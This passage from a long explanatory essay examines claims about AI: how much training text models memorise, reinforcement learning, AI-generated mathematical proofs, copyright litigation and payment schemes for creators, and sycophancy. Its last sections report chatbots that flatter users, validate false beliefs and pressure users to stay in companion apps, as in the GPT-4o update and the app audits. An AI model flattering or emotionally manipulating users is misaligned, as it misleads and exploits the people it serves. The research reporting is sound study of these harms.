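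Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion parameters, so on this estimate it could hold about 250 billion bits. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or 60 tokens for every bit of storage. A good model predicts ordinary text with a loss of roughly 2.5 bits per token, which is also about the least space in which anyone could store the text exactly with that model's help. At that rate, 250 billion bits would hold 100 billion tokens, or about 0.7 per cent of the training text.

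The true share is probably lower, since the weights also have to hold everything else the model has learned. The estimate applies a finding about small models to a much larger one, as the biggest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters. But it would have to be too low by a factor of more than a hundred for Llama to contain all of its training text.

Even a small share of 15 trillion tokens is a lot of text. The first Harry Potter book is about 100,000 tokens long, so 100 billion tokens would equal a million books of that length. A small percentage is also unlikely to reassure an author whose novel is among those memorised.

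Morris and colleagues also found that once a model had more text than it could memorise, it memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text outside its training data. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes a much smaller experiment that illustrates what a network can learn instead. The researchers trained a tiny network to add numbers on a kind of clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 2 makes 1, using under a third of the possible sums. At first the network memorised those sums and failed on the rest, but much later in training it began to get the rest right too. The researchers examined its inner workings and found that it was turning the numbers into angles and combining them with identities from trigonometry. None of the sums in its training data contained that method. Addition on a clock is much simpler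 than philosophy, but this is a clear case of a network representing something, which Lanier said these systems do not do.

### Learning from a checker

In pretraining, the correct answer is always what some person wrote. Since about 2024, AI companies have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks whether the answer is correct.

The model gets a problem, such as a piece of mathematics with a known answer, and makes, say, 16 attempts at it. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If four attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. The training program then makes the tokens in the four successful attempts more likely, because those attempts scored 0.75 above the average, and makes the tokens in the other twelve less likely. The model learns from its own attempts, so nobody has to show it how to solve the problem.

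The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions, and reported the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. Its answers grew longer, and it began rechecking its own steps.

Human data was still essential. People had written the pretraining text and set the problems, and the method only works if some attempts succeed, which would hardly ever happen without pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave Gordon-Levitt's side stronger support in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models try each problem many times, sometimes hundreds, and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. The models trained with reinforcement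 learning did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. On this evidence, the training had mostly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *ProRL*. They trained their model for much longer and on more kinds of task, and it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. "Within its range" is also vague. A program that typed letters at random would eventually produce any proof, but nobody would say that the program had contained the proof. If training turns a solution that would appear once in a million attempts into one that appears half the time, it has contributed something that the human text did not supply.

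Outside language models, AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner counterexample. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how the program was given the rules of Go but no human games. It started with random moves, played against itself, and learned from the results. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. People invented Go and wrote the program, but its skill did not consist of recombined human play. In the Tilly Norwood clip, Gordon-Levitt limited his claim to "AI, as we know it", which arguably excludes AlphaGo Zero, but he dropped that qualifier in October.

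### The new mathematics

Events in 2026 disproved the idea, respectable a few years ago, that AI can do nothing beyond what people have done. Mathematics is the best place to test the idea, because it is usually clear whether anyone has proved a statement before, and a computer can check whether a new proof is right.

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s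 most famous problem*, OpenAI had already used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and to produce 706 significant results that it released at once in October.

The check took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, describes two steps. They confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as their library states it, then ran the proof through several independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the part of Lean that does the checking is small and works by strict logic. It therefore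 does not share the statistical tendencies of the AI model whose work it checks.

Claude cannot have copied this proof from its training text, because mathematicians had looked for one for 167 years without publishing any that worked. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a 900-page proof without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months before, but he had not finished it, and mathematicians are still working through the draft. Understanding AI treats Masullo's proof as a rival to Alpöge's and reports no link between the two.

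The proof did depend on people. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". If "all it is is us", it is odd that the person who worked most closely on the proof could not confidently explain those steps. The Clay Mathematics Institute has yet to decide whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC that the rules date from before AI.

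Gordon-Levitt could still argue that Claude had recombined human ideas, though no human had put them together that way. That description seems about right for OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said it used many things "that people had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. Anthropic likewise describes Claude as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas in its account of a smaller result about the zeta function, a by-product of an earlier, unsuccessful attempt on the hypothesis (Anthropic).

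In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Keating says his first impression of the full proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make the ideas easier to find.

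The neuroscientist Tony Zador has tried to measure how widely the proof draws on different fields of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Zador adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of the computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching further than a person could. The numbers are rough because Zador, who says he is no mathematician, sorted the steps automatically, largely by file name. But they support the view that Claude recombined existing mathematics, on a scale that no human mathematician could attempt.

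The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that proving the hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Mathematicians count such connections as discoveries. Tao has said of the proof, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," and compared it to strip-mining (The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). His criticism is about how little the proof has taught mathematicians, and it can be fair even though the theorem is new.

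People contributed less to another result, three days later. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Researchers had known since the 1990s how to solve it in linear time using random choices, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The new algorithm does this without randomness, which had been an open problem for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the result in his November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

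Neither result shows which stage of training the ability came from, and both models had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, as had Khanna, Putterman, Song and everyone else who had worked on the problem. If "recombined" includes building a new proof out of known ideas, it describes most of what mathematicians do, and Gordon-Levitt's "nothing but" sets no limit on what AI can achieve. If it means something narrower, such as reshuffling what people had already worked out, these two results are counterexamples. He was right at Sundance that the tools would not work without human input, but his broader claim in October is harder to defend.

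## Could people be paid for what AI learns from them?

AI companies cannot build their models without human work, but that does not necessarily mean they owe anyone money for it. A film director may learn from a thousand films and owe their makers only the price of the tickets. Gordon-Levitt thinks AI companies are different because they put other people's work directly into a product and sell the result. At Fortune's conference he complained that technology companies take "100% of the economic upside" and leave "0%" to the people behind the training data. He also made a practical claim when he told a UN audience that systems could pay people for their intellectual property and personal data. The strength of that claim depends a great deal on which system he has in mind.

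### Data dignity

The idea comes from Jaron Lanier's *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). Lanier feared that a few companies would grow rich from digital technology while the middle class and the rest of the economy shrank. According to Knowledge at Wharton, his remedy was to pay people for the digital assets they give away, from personal data to designs for 3D printers. He proposed that online information keep a link to the person it came from, so that software could send that person a small payment whenever somebody used the information.

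Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl developed this into "data dignity" in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (Harvard Business Review, 2018). They wanted organisations they called "mediators of individual data" to bargain for large groups of people, much as trade unions do over wages. In *Data Dignity* (2020), Lanier and Balwit described the existing arrangement as barter, in which people exchange data and effort for free services. They argued that paying people instead would make them more willing and able to improve what is online.

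Gordon-Levitt presented his own version of the idea in an interview at the 2025 Web Summit in Lisbon. In *Your digital self should belong to you*, his transcript of the interview, he compares internet users to serfs. When kings owned all the land, he argues, a serf who claimed the plot he farmed would have sounded crazy, but societies became richer and kinder when ordinary people could own land. He wants people to own their ideas, data, content and voices in the same way, and to get a share when a technology company makes money from them.

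He doesn't object to other people reusing his work, as HITRECORD's members constantly reused one another's. He also likes the idea of two 15-year-olds in Mumbai using AI to make a film that looks as good as *The Avengers*. He wants them to share their earnings with the people whose work went into the tool, and he wants an AI company to pay them in turn if it trains on their film.

The comparison with serfs is weaker than it sounds, because a company that trains on a novel doesn't take it away from the novelist as a king could take a farmer's field. The novelist loses something only if the model costs her sales, commissions or fees she could otherwise have charged. American judges have spent much of the past two years arguing about those losses.

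### The law in late 2026

American copyright law allows some copying without permission or payment under a rule called fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. Courts are more likely to find fair use when the copying serves a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative use.

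Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also found fair use, based on the evidence the authors had presented. According to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), he warned that a flood of competing AI-written works could defeat the fair use defence in a better-prepared case.

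The first appeals court to consider fair use in AI training reached the opposite result, on rather different facts. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw and trained it on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. ROSS could have trained on the court opinions, which were free, and the judges wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying" (The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*). But ROSS's program only found existing passages. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the court distinguished it from models that write new text, and so left the main dispute open.

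The ruling may still matter a good deal to people who want payment, because the court counted damage to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Chhabria had refused to count lost licence fees against Meta. The argument for counting them is circular, since an author loses a fee only if the law entitled her to charge one. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, every licence an AI company buys will make it harder for the company to argue that it may copy similar material without paying.

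The next big decision will come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing the combined cases of The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). In September the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and he had not ruled by mid-November.

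On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The actors' and writers' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the publishers, while library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Authors Alliance support OpenAI (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The dispute is therefore not simply between creative people and technology companies. The US Justice Department also supports OpenAI, and told the court that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Eslinger, 2026, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

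European Union law has a specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. It lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner opts out. The EU's Court of Justice is now considering its first generative AI case, which a Hungarian website operator, Like Company, brought against Google over the chatbot Gemini.

On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, said in an opinion that the exception generally covers training. But he urged the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He was stricter about the chatbot's answers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. In his view, Google may infringe a publisher's rights if Gemini gets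 past a paywall to reach an article, or if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that nobody needs to read the original. Anyone remains free to use the facts in the article. The opinion does not bind the court, but the judges follow most such opinions and will rule within months, according to Landauro and Foo (2026) in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*.

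National courts in Europe have disagreed about whether an AI model is a copy of what it learned from. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed songwriters' rights because its models had memorised their lyrics and could reproduce them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI, was not an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data. The claimant, Getty Images, took that point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

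Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures, but its witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside Britain. A company can easily avoid a payment rule that depends on where training happens.

### Licences and levies

An individual licence is a contract in which an AI company pays the owner of some material an agreed price. Such deals are now fairly common in news. Sostav's *Суд проверит использование новостного контента в ответах Google Gemini* mentions that Google has agreed to pay 400 publications for material used in AI. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) calls for voluntary, negotiated licences of this kind and a duty on AI companies to disclose what they have used. Without disclosure,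 a publisher may be unable to prove that a company used its articles. Like Company, for example, failed to produce any evidence about training.

Gordon-Levitt dislikes the deals he has read about because many are one-off payments that also waive claims over past copying. He would rather have creators hold out for a continuing share of revenue. A share would be worth more if AI companies keep growing, but a lump sum gives a struggling newspaper money now, with none of the risk. Either way, the contract is with the publisher, which doesn't have to pass the money on to its reporters.

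Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues that licensing cannot cover everything a language model learns from. He supports neither side in the OpenAI case. A heading in Sag (2026), *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, reads "content licensing at internet scale is impossible." Negotiating separately for each of the publishers' 10.8 million works, at an hour per work, would take a lawyer working 2,000 hours a year 5,400 years, but one contract can cover a newspaper's whole archive, so licensing is feasible for large owners. It is much harder for the millions of people who wrote blog posts, reviews and forum comments, often under false names, and whose individual shares would be less than the cost of mailing a contract.

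A collective licence deals with part of this problem. A radio station pays a collecting society for the right to play a whole catalogue instead of negotiating with every songwriter. The society divides the money among its members, mostly according to how often stations play their songs. GEMA, the German music society that won the Munich case, proposed in 2024 that companies selling generative AI should pay 30 per cent of their net income from those products to use its members' music. Nordic countries also let some societies license the work of non-members, unless those people object.

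A government can also impose a levy. Since 1965, German law has required makers of recording equipment to pay a charge, because people use it to copy music at home and nobody can police them. Collecting societies distribute the money to rights holders. An AI levy could work similarly, with the state setting the rate and AI companies paying. It would compensate people even if Judge Stein and other courts ruled that training was lawful.

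Dividing the money would be harder than in radio. A station can list the songs it played, but a chatbot's answer comes with no list of the texts that shaped it. A society could pay by the number of words each member had in the training data, but that would reward people for writing a lot. Paying by book sales would mostly reward authors who were already doing well.

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit. In July 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and the authors and publishers who had sued it in *Bartz*. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to Scripps News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over books used to train Claude*. That is about $3,100 a book, of which about $210 goes to the lawyers, who receive $101 million in total.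 Authors and publishers divide the rest, so an author who splits it evenly with her publisher would get around $1,450, less some administrative costs.

Owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books by the time the judge approved the settlement, which shows that large numbers of people can be paid, at least when they are easy to identify. Some people objected that the total was too small or that the deal wrongly left them out, but the judge overruled them. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that others opted out and are suing the company separately.

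However, Anthropic paid because it had downloaded the books from pirate sites, not because it had trained Claude on them. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use. The company settled to avoid a trial over the piracy, in which the damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Alsup had also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off the bindings, scan the pages and destroy the originals (Thubron, in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*). Under his ruling, a company could buy one second-hand copy of a novel and train on it without paying the author. The $3,100 is therefore a poor guide to what training on a book is worth. The settlement also covers only past conduct, so it is the kind of one-off payment that Gordon-Levitt objects to.

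### Paying by contribution

At Sundance, Gordon-Levitt described the system he would prefer. Each time a model produced something, software would rank the inputs by how much they mattered and pay their owners accordingly (HitRecord). He compared this to YouTube sharing advertising revenue with the people who make its videos, but admitted that nobody had yet built the technology to do it for AI. Researchers have worked out the mathematics and tested it on a small scale.

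Most of this work uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns together. Imagine that the contributors join the group one at a time, and that each receives whatever his or her arrival adds to the total. Because the order matters, the method averages over every possible order. In symbols, if v(S) is what a set of contributors S can earn and there are n contributors in all, then contributor i receives

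φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not include i. The second bracket is what i adds to S, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Suppose a model learns from three sources. A and B are near-duplicates, such as two newspapers' versions of the same agency report, and are worth 6 whether the model has one or both. C covers a different subject and always adds 3. All three together are worth 9, and they can be added in six possible orders.

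| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each source gets 3. If B did not exist, A would get 6, so duplication halves what A and B would each earn alone. A simpler method, which measures how much worse the model would be without each source, would pay out only 3 of the 9. A and B would get nothing, because without either one the model would still have the other.

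Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied this to real models in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. They scored each set of sources by how much more likely a model trained on it was to produce a given output than a model trained without any of the copyrighted sources. In one experiment, they took an image generator trained on other artists and trained it further on paintings by every combination of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The painter whose style a picture resembled got the largest share.

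The results were less convincing when none of the sources was relevant. Wang and colleagues trained a model on logos from Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, then asked it for a Coca-Cola logo. The four brands received nearly equal shares, which the researchers counted as a success because no owner got an unfair advantage. But a scheme that paid out the whole royalty by these shares would give each brand about a quarter of the money for a logo that none of them had supplied.

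Calculating the shares exactly also takes a lot of computing power, because each combination of sources needs its own model. Four sources have 16 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. Researchers can reduce the computation by sampling some of the combinations or by estimating contributions during training. But Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of large owners, and warn that the results for very small sources would be minimal and unreliable.

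People could also cheat by registering the same data again under another name. If A's owner did this, there would be three copies, each earning 2, so A's owner would collect 4 and B's owner only 2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it for later work.

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology report a more basic problem, that AI-generated images often can't be traced to particular works in the training data. They built image generators out of many small models, each trained on a different part of the data. They could then remove an artist's influence completely by switching off every small model trained on that artist's work, and check whether the generator still made the same picture. The more images they trained on, the less the picture changed when they removed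 any one artist. In one case, a generator trained on 50,000 artworks made a picture whose closest match was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. When they removed all of Jones's work, the picture hardly changed.

Dai and Gifford's largest training set had about 160,000 images, while commercial generators learn from up to a billion. On this evidence, Gordon-Levitt's ranking would often have no clear winner. But Dai and Gifford tested removing one person at a time, the method that pays A and B nothing in the example above. They note that their findings do not rule out measuring what larger groups contribute. It may well be possible to estimate what landscape painters together added to a picture, even if no one can find out what Jones added.

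People have another reason to act as a group, which appears once the AI company is given a share. The calculations so far give it nothing, although it built the model. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the company as one more contributor, without which the others can earn nothing. In the example, the company would then get 5.5 of the 9, C would get 1.5, and A and B would get 1 each. A and B have little bargaining power because their data is the same and the company needs only one copy. If they agreed to offer their data only together, they would get 3 between them instead of 2, and the company's share would fall to 4.5. This supports Lanier and Weyl's proposal that people should bargain through mediators, since most people's data resembles that of many others.

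### An equal dividend

Much personal data is not anyone's intellectual property. Copyright protects the way a person writes about a holiday, but not the fact that she went on it. Paying people for personal data as well as intellectual property, as Gordon-Levitt proposed at the UN, would require either a new legal right or a tax on AI companies, with the proceeds shared equally among everyone. A big advantage of equal payments is that nobody has to trace whose data was used.

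The payment would also be very small. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, and Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives $17 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. A tenth of the combined $118 billion is $11.8 billion. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, estimated in 2025 that about 6 billion people use the internet, so each would get about two dollars a year. In many countries, delivering the money would cost a large part of that.

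Supporters could reply that other companies would pay too and that revenue is growing fast, but ten times as much money would still come to only about $20 per person. A government could pay its own residents more by leaving out everyone else. If the $11.8 billion went only to Americans, each would get about $35, although people all over the world wrote the training text. A better reply may be that the money would be more useful if it were pooled. Two dollars wouldn't change anyone's life, but $11.8 billion a year would pay for a lot of local journalism, translation or schooling.

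### Who could afford to pay?

Gordon-Levitt worries that a handful of companies will control too much, and a badly designed payment scheme could make that more likely. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement cost it less than a tenth of one quarter's revenue. A new company or a university that had to find even a small part of that sum before it could train a model would probably give up. Library associations and digital rights groups may have their own reasons for siding with OpenAI, but the risk to newcomers is a strong reason for anyone who wants OpenAI to have more competitors.

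The objection applies mainly to fees that developers must pay in advance. A percentage of sales would cost a company little until it had customers, and a law could exempt the first few million dollars. Large companies would pay much more, which is presumably what Gordon-Levitt wants. They could still handle the paperwork more easily, so a flat rate would burden small firms less than having to calculate every contributor's share.

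Researchers who give their models away are a harder case, because they have no sales revenue to share. The US Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that non-commercial research that does not reproduce the original works is likely to be fair use. EU law already lets universities and other research organisations mine text they can lawfully access, and owners cannot opt out. A company could exploit such an exemption by letting a university or charity do the copying, then selling products built on the result. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on images from a collection of links assembled by LAION, a German non-profit.

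A government could close most of that gap by charging whoever sells the AI service instead of charging for training. Researchers could then publish a model without owing anything, but a company that charged customers to use it would pay. Like sales tax on an imported car, the charge would apply no matter where the model was made, so training on foreign servers, which defeated Getty's claim, would not exempt the company.

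## Are chatbots trained to win affection, and does that weaken empathy?

Gordon-Levitt has complained that chatbots "are being trained to hijack your intimacy." His complaint concerns the later stage of development, when companies turn a program that predicts text into one that people like talking to. KSL reports that at an AI conference in Utah in late 2025, he argued that people who form their idea of a relationship by talking to chatbots will end up "lacking empathy" and unable to relate to one another. He also suggested that Meta has a financial motive, since it makes its money from advertising and forming a relationship with people is a good way to keep their attention.

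Researchers know a good deal about why chatbots are so friendly and how people respond to them, but much less about whether chatbots have weakened anyone's empathy.

### Training for approval

A model fresh from pretraining can continue almost any text, but it has no particular manners. Companies usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. In this preference training, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Once the developers have many thousands of such choices, they train a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score, r. They fit the scores to the choices with the formula

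P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Two answers with the same score each have a 50 per cent chance of being the one a person picks. An answer that scores one point more than the other has a 73 per cent chance. Companies then train the chatbot with the same kind of reinforcement learning they use for mathematics, but with the reward model's score in place of the checker's result. This makes high-scoring answers more likely.

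Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for help with a letter to her landlord. One answer gives her advice, and another gives the same advice but first tells her how well she is coping with a stressful situation. If people prefer the warm answer 55 per cent of the time, the formula scores it ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than the plain one. A chatbot that merely reflected this very slight preference would write the warm version 55 per cent of the time. But training pushes the chatbot towards the answer with the highest score, which is always the warm one.

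Developers normally limit this by penalising the model for drifting too far from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training would multiply the odds of a warm answer by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a model that started out writing warm and plain answers equally often would end up writing warm ones 88 per cent of the time. With β = 0.05, the figure is 98 per cent. The people who compared the answers had only a slight preference between them, and nobody in this example wanted the woman to grow fond of a chatbot.

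Preference training can also work against flattery. If one answer is more accurate and people notice, it might get a full point for accuracy, easily outweighing 0.2 for warmth. Warmth does the most harm when people can't tell that the warmer answer is less accurate or gives worse advice. Someone who asks whether she was right in a quarrel with her sister is likely to prefer the answer that takes her side, and neither she nor the chatbot has heard the sister's account. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's resulting tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than give accurate answers or good advice.

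The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and several other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

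An example with invented numbers shows how easily that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs-up signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the thumbs-up signal has the rest, the frank answer scores higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. A lead of the same size turned warmth into a habit in the landlord example.

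OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, so it was not trying to build a flatterer. But before the launch, some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it, so the company released it despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision. Gordon-Levitt is right that training made the chatbot ingratiating, though the company's mistake in this case was trusting its users' approval too much.

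In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured how misleading such feedback can be. In one of Meta's Llama models, they found a pattern of internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model more or less inclined to seek a relationship. Strengthening it made the model joke, describe feelings and claim to have lived through things, while weakening it made the model formal and cold. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with the model at one of five settings for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

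In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more so. They never found the friendly versions more helpful. A company that asks people to judge single answers will therefore overestimate how much friendliness they want in the long run.

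Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on short-term approval would produce such a trend, but so would deliberately making chatbots friendlier, which some companies have chosen to do. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) points out that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with its users.

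Their experiment suggests that a company can train a chatbot only for warmth and also get sycophancy. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the answers in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They asked both the warm and original versions questions with definite answers about medicine, trivia, common myths and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and it was also wider than average when the user mentioned being sad.

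Retraining can itself damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and one did better. The likely explanation is that warmth and agreement tend to go together in human writing. People soften hard truths for their friends, and a model trained to sound like a friend learns to do the same.

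### Keeping people in the conversation

A company can also design a product to hold people's attention, whatever model it uses. Gordon-Levitt has compared the algorithms in AI toys to "slot machines", according to Fortune. There is little public evidence that companies design general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. OpenAI looks at usage patterns, among other measures, when it tests an update, so it does see whether people use a new version more. The reward signals it lists include whether users like an answer but not how long they stay, though it does not claim that the list is complete.

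His charge fits AI companions better. These are chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. The makers of companion apps plainly want users to feel affection, because that is what they sell. Replika, for example, advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares". Most such apps earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they generally gain when people stay longer.

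De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five commercial apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. These replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, pleas that the companion would suffer, and hints at something interesting yet to be revealed. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. It was zero on the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to improve wellbeing.

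The audit is good evidence of how the apps behave but not of what their makers intended. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, and a jealous boyfriend character may beg someone to stay because jealous boyfriends do so in the stories the model learned from. But the result for Flourish suggests that a company can prevent this behavior if it wants to. The pressure also came after only four messages, so it can hardly have depended on a long relationship with the user.

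De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot named Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones. After the ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When Jessie mentioned having one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.23. The other four tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

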